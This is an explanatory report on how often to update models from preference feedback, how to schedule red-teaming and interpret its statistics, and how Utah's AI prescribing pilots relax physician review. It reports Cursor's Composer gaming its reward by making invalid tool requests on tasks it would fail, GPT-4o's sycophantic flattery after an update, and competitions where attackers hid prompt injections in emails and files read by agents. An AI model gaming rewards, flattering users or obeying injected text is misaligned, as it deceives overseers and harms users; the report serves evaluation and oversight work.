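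If half the networks predict a probability of 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. If all of them predict 0.5, the variance is zero. Both choices are then equally likely according to every network, and one more label would add little information. In one example, where the prompt asked for the sentiment of a sentence, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

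Asghari and colleagues plot win rates for the periodic and plain online schedules but don't say how many labels either one saves. They note that earlier work on choosing informative comparisons reported savings of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. If guided queries contributed a similar factor here, and the factors multiply, everything else, including the more intensive policy training, would account for a remaining factor of two to five. This estimate is rough because guided queries may work better when updates are frequent.

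A comparison of methods with the same update frequency gives clearer evidence that the choice of queries matters. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) tested four methods that all updated continuously, on models with one to eight billion parameters. Their own method uses several reward models, each of which selects the response it scores highest among 20 responses to a prompt. The prompt goes to the rater if the selections are split, and the reward models supply the label if they mostly agree.

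For the same number of rater labels, this method had the highest win rates, slightly ahead of another method that seeks informative comparisons and well ahead of one that used random pairs. Frequency cannot explain these differences. Better queries may not explain all of the method's lead, because the labels from the reward models also gave it additional training data. Here, too, a reward model served as the rater.

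Christiano and colleagues also guided their queries by choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Developers can also choose informative comparisons without updating after every label. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, developed a method that suits data collected in batches. It identifies the best existing model for each kind of prompt and concentrates comparisons where the ranking is most uncertain. On three sets of real language model evaluations, it needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling. The candidate models stayed fixed, so the results show that developers can choose better comparisons when working in batches, but not how well this would work while a model is being trained.

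### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices with their best method would match one billion with offline training. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices:

w = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between methods. If the better method has a larger exponent b, its advantage keeps growing. If it needs one-tenth as many choices as the other method when it uses 20,000, and one-thousandth as many when it uses one million, its exponent is about 2.2 times as large. If its exponent were only 1.8 times as large, with the same advantage at 20,000 choices, it would need about 1/230 as many at one million.

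The projection also depends on the offline curve remaining accurate up to one billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. The experiment measured the tenfold saving under simulated conditions, but the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation that small errors in the curves could change greatly.

### Meta's test of the interval

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) varied the interval more directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. DPO makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured relative to a reference model.

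The policy learned at every training step under every schedule. The schedules differed in how often the copy of the model that wrote the responses received the policy's latest weights. In the offline version, that copy was never updated, so the original model wrote all the responses.

For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems:

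| Latest weights sent | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Sending new weights every 100 steps achieved nearly all of the gain. The differences among the last three rows are about as large as the reported standard errors (1.1 to 1.2 points on Math500). Those errors measure variation across repeated answers from the trained models, so they may understate how much results would differ with a second training run.

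For ordinary requests, an existing reward model scored the responses, and the highest and lowest scorers formed each training pair. Two other language models, an older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then judged the results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard:

| Latest weights sent | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
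| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Offline training again scored far below the other schedules. Lanchantin and colleagues describe those others as similar, which fits most of the table. But in the last column, updating every 10 steps scored 7.4 points below updating every step, more than the reported margins of about two points can explain.

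Training on these requests was too unstable with an interval of 100 steps. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in about 32 steps. With an interval of 100, it would have trained on the same responses about three times before new ones arrived. The mathematics set had over 250,000 problems, so this repetition may account for some of the instability.

Frequent updates did not guarantee stability either. In mathematics, responses could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed fixed instead of moving with the policy, and scores fell too. The DeepMind experiment gave a similar reason to use a moving anchor. With ordinary requests, responses tended to grow longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for length when choosing which version of each model to test.

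### Do the two experiments conflict?

Much of the difference between the DeepMind and Meta results disappears when their update intervals are in the same units. DeepMind's results seem to favor updating as often as possible, while Meta's suggest that an occasional update is enough. In Meta's experiment on ordinary requests, an interval of 10 steps covered about 310 prompts. In DeepMind's periodic schedule, the interval was 25,600 choices, roughly 80 times as many. If Meta's mathematics runs used a similar number of prompts per step, 100 steps would cover about 3,100.

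The results are therefore compatible with a curve that rises steeply as the interval shrinks from the whole project to a few thousand comparisons and then flattens. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and others in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation.

The experiments also differed in what waiting made out of date. Meta's answer checker and reward model were complete from the start, so infrequent updates could only make the responses out of date. DeepMind's reward model had to learn from the choices as they arrived, so waiting affected both the responses and the reward model. Human feedback is closer to DeepMind's situation in this respect, so Meta's result may not apply directly to labeling projects.

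Neither experiment shows which interval is best for human raters. To find it, researchers would have to keep the training method fixed, vary the interval from 64 to 25,600 comparisons, and include the delays and changing standards of real raters. In both experiments, never refreshing the responses led to worse results, and Meta's results give little reason to update after every comparison.

### Retraining on users' reactions within hours

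A product can avoid the labeling delay if its users react immediately. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described such a system in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

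0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so even a fast schedule of 1.5 to 2 hours gave each version a batch of about 25 to 33 million. Few labeling projects could match that schedule, because their raters must read and compare whole responses.

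In 2026, Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and updated it in cycles of about five hours. The company found that Composer had learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. At first, training discarded any case in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Fast updates let a company correct a scoring mistake quickly, but the model can also learn to exploit one sooner.

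Learning from users also limits what a developer can try, because users, unlike paid raters, are worse off when responses are poor. Li and colleagues therefore treat deployment as a separate stage, with its own rule for choosing responses.

### The sycophancy rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial but together may have caused the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

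A modest change in weights can reverse which response training favors. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favors the flattering response when 0.3w > 0.2(1 − w), or w > 0.4. Raising w from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore shift training from favoring the frank response to favoring the flattering one.

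OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called that decision a mistake.

The update was a single release, so the case is weak evidence against frequent updating. The more direct problem was that the feedback signal rewarded immediate approval. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings would only have measured that approval more precisely. A slower release might have helped, but only if someone had used the time to investigate the testers' concerns.

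Frequent updates could make this kind of failure harder to notice. Suppose the share of flattering responses rises by half a percentage point with each of 20 updates, or 10 points in total. The number of test cases needed to detect a change is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting the rise from one update takes about 400 times as many cases as detecting the total rise. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one may miss the trend, so it should also compare new versions with a fixed older one.

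## How should red-teaming rounds be scheduled, and what can their results prove?

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and standard evaluations rarely reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Red teaming is a search for such problems. In each round, people attack a fixed version of a model. The developer then retrains the model or adds safeguards, and people attack the new version. The attacks are fully adaptive, because an attacker reads each response before choosing the next input, but the model changes only in batches.

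### Three rounds and twenty rounds

Two older experiments measured what extra rounds of search and retraining achieve. Both used natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads a passage and judges whether a second sentence follows from it. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes three rounds in which paid annotators tried to write sentences that the current model would misjudge. Other people checked that each apparent error was real. The share of sentences with a confirmed error was 18.3% in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round included new kinds of text; on Wikipedia passages like those in the earlier rounds, its share was 6.9%. After the first round the researchers also switched from a model called BERT to a stronger one, RoBERTa, so retraining does not explain the whole improvement.

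In each round, Nie and colleagues set aside a new test set of only sentences that had fooled that round's model. The table shows the percentage that BERT judged correctly after training on successive rounds. Guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
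| Plus all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

The zero is by design, because BERT was the model that annotators fooled in round 1. Training on that round's data fixed many failures of the same kind but hardly helped with those that annotators found later. A developer who stopped after one round of repairs would have seen a large improvement on the first test but had little protection against the next round of red-teaming.

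Some annotators' sentences went only into the test sets. Before training on any of the new data, BERT scored about 20% both on these annotators' sentences and on the test sets as a whole. After training on all three rounds, it scored 50.5% overall but only 46.3% on these annotators' sentences, so part of the apparent improvement came from learning particular people's habits. A red team can run the same check by keeping some members' findings out of training.

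Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of about a day each, using only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. Three groups of annotators each wrote 550 sentences per round. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. The researchers then trained models on each group's sentences and tested them on about 1,000 new sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

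After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences performed best. After 20 rounds, the one trained on sentences aimed at the retrained model performed best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. People averaged 93.2%. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on the same three sets, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those aimed at the fixed model and 85.8% with those aimed at the retrained one. Trying to fool a model therefore raised the newer model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and retraining the target model between rounds added another 1.2.

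However, adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones and gave no advantage on tests from other sources. Wallace and colleagues also did not vary the length of a round, so their results cannot show whether 20 rounds of 550 sentences work better than five rounds of 2,200. But both experiments suggest that one or two rounds are too few, which fits the earlier theoretical result that learning against an opponent takes many more batches than learning from random cases.

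### Competitions in waves

Recent public competitions have been much larger. Gray Swan AI, which runs a red-teaming platform, has held several against AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that ran for four weeks in March and April 2025, with new scenarios each week. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one with three waves over three weeks. Participants hid attacks in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a file, and an attack counted only if the agent's final reply did not reveal it.

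| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes by another count | 12.7% of sessions | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

Each new wave in these competitions introduced new scenarios, and repairs to the models came later. After the second competition, the organizers gave developers the attacks on their own models and said they would try to hold a new competition every quarter. If developers retrain their models between competitions, each round of finding attacks and repairing models will take about three months.

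### What the share of successes measures

The last two rows of the table describe the same successes in each competition, but they differ by a factor of about four. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) counts successes a third way. The organizers retried selected attacks that had worked, this time on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models.

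Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem by comparing red teaming to a clinical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison of three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, yet red-teaming studies often compare success rates that differ in a similar way. In their example, a new attack method succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Suppose the older method's 40% comes from a single attempt at each goal. If its users could make two independent attempts and count a success whenever either worked, the rate would be

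1 − 0.6² = 64%

The counting rule could therefore explain almost all of the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a clear meaning only when the evaluator has specified the attackers' goals, the criteria for success and the attack conditions.

Even a well-defined success rate differs from the rate at which a system fails in use, because attackers concentrate on what works. In the red-teaming example near the start, the success rate was 18% and the failure rate in use was about 1.2%. Participants in the later competition also saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks of this type, and say the results do not show how often such attacks happen.

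Comparisons between models in the same competition are more informative. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models faced 130 to 160 people. However, a few skilled participants achieved many of the successes and could choose where to spend their effort, so small differences between models may mean little.

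Statistical corrections are unlikely to turn the results of a red-team search into a failure rate. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) derives valid tests for data from an adaptive search, but its method requires a search rule that an analyst can write down exactly, and human attackers don't follow one.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

A single reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but finding no failures proves much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low, and that a red team's findings can depend on its makeup and the number of attack rounds.

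Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to measure how much an unsuccessful search should count. Let q₁ be the chance that the team would break an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it would break an acceptably safe one. An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure to break a model raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If it would break 85% of safe models instead, the odds rise by only half. A red team with a very high success rate may therefore provide little evidence of safety when it fails, because it would usually have broken a safe model too. Developers rarely know either rate, but they could estimate q₁, the rate for unsafe models, by having the same team attack older versions with known flaws.

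### Search and sample separately

A developer who wants both to find failures and to measure how common they are can split the work in two. The red team searches adaptively, and the developer uses everything it finds to make repairs. Separately, an evaluator draws prompts at random from expected use, runs them on a frozen version of the system, and grades the responses by a rule written beforehand. The evaluator then estimates the failure rate from this sample alone.

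As Hait points out, the mix of prompts that an evaluator samples need not match the mix that the estimate describes. An evaluator can sample a rare kind of prompt more heavily and correct for it by weighting each result by

share of prompts in use / share of prompts in the sample

In the red-teaming example, a rare kind of prompt makes up 1% of use and fails 20% of the time, while other prompts fail 1% of the time. If the rare kind makes up half of a 1,000-prompt sample, its 100 expected failures are weighted by 0.02 each, and the 5 expected failures on other prompts are weighted by 1.98 each. The total is 11.9 per 1,000, which matches the true rate of 1.19%. The red team's own inputs cannot be included in this calculation, because nobody knows how likely an ordinary user would be to send them.

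### The rule of three

A sample without failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Kaur credits this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts without a failure. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. For 300 prompts, the limits with zero, one and two failures are 1.0%, 1.6% and 2.1%.

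The tests have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests do not count as 300 independent tests if the model tends to handle all ten the same way. The grader also has to recognize failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 prompts with no detected failures is 1.25%.

As failures get rarer, ruling them out by sampling soon takes too many prompts to be practical. Kaur considers a developer who claims to have halved a failure rate and reports no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test. If the claimed drop is from 1% to 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If it is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the odds rise by only 30%. Even with 100,000 prompts, finding no failures cannot double the odds when the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for very rare and serious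 harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### How retraining spoils a test

The rule of three is valid only if nobody has used the test prompts to change the model. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 3,000 random prompts, and the developer trains it until it handles those 30 correctly. Rerunning the same 3,000 prompts produces no failures, so the rule appears to put the failure rate below 0.1%. But if the training fixed only those 30 prompts, users still see failures about 1% of the time.

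A test can lose its value even if the developer sees only scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using made-up data in which 10,000 features had no connection to the label a program had to predict. They used half of the data for training and kept the other half, the holdout, for testing. They selected features whose chance correlation with the label had the same direction in both halves, and let the 500 strongest vote. The resulting program scored over 63% on the holdout, though its true accuracy was 50%. Each feature matched the holdout slightly by chance, and the vote combined 500 of these small matches into a much higher score.

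Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what each test reveals. One version, called Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model together with its score on the training data.
2. The algorithm privately compares that score with the score on the holdout.
3. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals only that they agree.
4. If they are not, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers.

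In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, but it is poorly suited to measuring rare failures. The experiment treated scores within 4 percentage points as close, and a developer trying to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.1% needs far more precision. The formula that Dwork and colleagues proved also requires a very large holdout, about 41 million cases, to guarantee answers to ten questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence. They used looser settings in their own experiment and say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use.

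### Dividing 3,000 prompts among ten rounds

A simpler solution is to use new prompts in every round. A developer with 3,000 random test prompts and ten rounds can use 300 per round and train on each set afterward. The results are less precise because each round uses fewer prompts. If a round finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 prompts tested a single version.

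Even the 1% limit is too optimistic if the developer plans to release the first version that passes. Suppose all ten versions fail on 1% of prompts. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 300 new prompts, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer can allow 0.5% per round, which raises the limit to 5.3/n, or about 1.8%.

The developer can divide the prompts unequally. If early results serve only to guide repairs, nine rounds could use 100 prompts each and leave 2,100 for the version intended for release. If that final test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.14%. Group sequential trials with strict early thresholds similarly save most of their permitted error for the end. But if the final version fails, no fresh prompts remain to test its replacement.

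Another option is to keep all 3,000 prompts secret and reuse them, telling the developer only whether each version passed. Dwork and colleagues show that such answers do little harm when few different histories of answers are possible. Suppose a version passes only if it has no failures, and the developer releases the first one that passes. By round seven, the developer has learned from the test only that six versions failed. The seventh version would have been the same whichever prompts caused those failures, so the old prompts test it as well as new ones would. Allowing for ten chances to pass, the limit is 5.3/3,000, or about 0.18%, a tenth of the limit with 300 new prompts per round.

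Reusing the prompts need not require ten times as much grading either. A grader can stop at the first failure, which comes after about 100 prompts on average for a version that fails 1% of the time. But the standard is so strict that a good version, with a true failure rate of 0.05%, would pass 3,000 prompts only 22% of the time, compared with 86% for 300 prompts. The developer also cannot see the failing prompts, so all the information for repairs has to come from the red team. If anyone reveals even the topic of a failure, the calculation no longer holds.

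### How much damage reuse does in practice

The measured damage from reusing tests has often been smaller than this theory suggests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition tests that researchers had reused for almost ten years. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet. If researchers had merely been adapting their models to the old images, later gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

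*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses why reusing test sets did so little harm. One explanation is that successive models are similar, so thousands of submissions amount to far fewer separate attempts to fit the test. Another, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who look only at whether a model beats the previous best learn little about the test from the many models that don't.

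This is reassuring for ranking models, but less so for certifying a failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which means its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Red teaming also creates a more direct risk than the image tests did, because developers commonly train on the inputs that caused failures.

### Choosing the winner

Picking the best of many scores overstates performance even if no model has adapted to the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this winner's curse on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models had each solved 79.2%, and luck contributed an estimated 0.9 percentage points of that score. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for the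 top model ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To estimate the overstatement, they repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks (268 of the 500 in this case) and compared the best model's score on that set with its score on all the tasks. The correction is the average excess, scaled down because the full test has less chance error. They checked the method by choosing winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across the benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

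The curse gets worse when a company can try many versions and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to see how far apart luck alone could put the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model.

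A developer faces the same problem after red teaming if it tests several repaired versions and releases the one with the fewest failures. The safest remedy is to use one random sample to choose the version and another to estimate its failure rate.

### When to stop looking

A developer also has to decide when further testing is unlikely to reveal anything new. A method from the 1950s estimates this from how often known failures recur. It is named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) gives the formula:

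chance that the next test reveals something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose 3,000 random prompts produce 40 failures of 15 kinds, and six of those kinds appeared only once. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind of failure is about 6/3,000, or 0.2%. If every kind had appeared more than once, the estimate would be zero. The same paper warns that a stopping rule that uses only this formula may stop too early when the sample is small. For example, after 100 tests with no failures, the formula gives zero, while the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 3%.

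Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, replace the estimate with an anytime-valid upper limit, based on the kind of bet described earlier. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is still at least u, the gambler multiplies the current wealth after each random test by

1 + λ × (u − X)

where X is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. As before, reaching 20 is enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. With λ = 1 and u = 1%, a single bet needs about 300 tests in a row with nothing new, much as in the rule of three.

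The chance of a new failure falls with every discovery, so it may begin above u and later drop below it. A bet that lost heavily during the early discoveries would recover slowly. Li and colleagues therefore divide the gambler's initial stake among bets that begin at different times. This makes the full method slower than a single well-timed bet. On records of real sessions with coding agents, the full method still gave tighter limits than standard ones based on the Good–Turing formula, including one designed for a single look at the data.

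The guarantee depends on a definition of "new" that the developer fixes beforehand, since broad categories make new failures seem to run out sooner. It also assumes that the chance of a new failure can only fall. Li and colleagues allow developers to count a failure as already seen if an existing safeguard would prevent it. But retraining can introduce failures that the earlier version did not have, so a cautious developer would then restart the count. The limit also ignores severity, so a remaining 0.1% chance of a new failure could mean a typing error or a deleted database.

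Neither method suits the adaptive search, because both require random samples. Counting successes doesn't show how many different weaknesses the search found either, because one approach can succeed many times. In the later Gray Swan competition, participants could reuse an approach, and some approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with attempts, but with this much reuse, the rise doesn't establish that the supply of different weaknesses is endless.

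Comparing the findings of two red teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Software inspectors use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate missed defects. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of failure, the other finds 20, and 12 are common to both. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, there are about 50 in total, of which the teams have found 38. In practice both teams tend to find the easy failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what remains too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but it isn't safe to stop just because the estimate is low.

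## When can human review of a deployed system be relaxed?

Testing before release can only limit how often a system might fail, so operators often start by having people check every decision and reduce the checking as results come in. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. On October 5, 2026, a one-year pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health chooses skin treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne, without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review its work in three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe them:

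1. Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The system issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review them afterward, every week.
3. Physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement.

The first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500, according to the company's announcement, as summarized in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Leib, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state and the company both describe a monthly sample, so that is probably the actual rule.

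### What each stage can show

If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. With no errors in 500, the limit is about 0.6%. Leib reports that the pilot requires only 95% agreement with physicians to move to the next stage, along with no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Five disagreements in 100 prescriptions would meet the 95% agreement target, yet the true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. With 25 disagreements in 500, it could be as high as about 7%. A system that physicians disagree with 8% of the time has an 18% chance of passing a single check after 100 prescriptions. That chance would be higher if the company could apply whenever its running agreement rate reached 95%, unless the state used an anytime-valid test.

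The condition on serious adverse events is stricter, but it reveals little about rare harm. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, a stage with 500 patients would have only a 5% chance of including a case.

No results from the acne pilot appear to be public yet. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. Its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

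### The earlier renewal pilots

In a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah has since approved a similar pilot from Legion Health. The Doctronic rules come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Legion rules come from a separate summary by the same office.

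| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
| Physician approves first | 250 patients | 250 cases | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews all afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Up to 500 patients |
| Later sample | 5–10% a month | Random, monthly | At least 10% a month |
| Required agreement | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

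Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly. It was still in the first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

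The 91% would fail Nolla's 95% requirement, but the remaining 9% is not the system's error rate, because physicians also disagree with one another. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and usually sided with the system. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approves it favors the system. Suppose each physician would mistakenly approve 20% of unsuitable renewals, independently of the other. Requiring both approvals, as in Nolla's first stage, would let 4% of unsuitable renewals through, while requiring only one would let 36% through.

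The state has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the state approves. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4% of requests would have supplied only about ten of the first 250. Even if all ten decisions were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, compared with 1.2% after 250 correct decisions. Separate counts take longer, however. With nine equally common groups, physicians would have to approve 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250.

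Changes to the system can also make earlier results less relevant. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many of its referrals were unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state is in no hurry to make this change. It also reports that Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warned that vendors may change an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received. The Doctronic agreement allows regular updates and does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after one. An adjustment meant to reduce referrals would affect the borderline cases, where mistakes are most likely, so the earlier agreement rate would be weak evidence about the new version.

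### Dose escalation and monitoring committees

Early cancer trials relax caution in similar steps. In the common "3+3" design, three patients receive a dose of a new drug. If none has a serious side effect within a set period, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and investigators raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. If two or more patients at one dose have serious side effects, investigators stop raising the dose.

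These groups are so small that a dose which seriously harms 30% of patients has a 49% chance of passing. The design limits the damage by giving the next dose to only three patients at first and waiting for their results before raising the dose again. Utah's stages require more cases, but the final step is larger, because review falls from every prescription to as few as one in ten.

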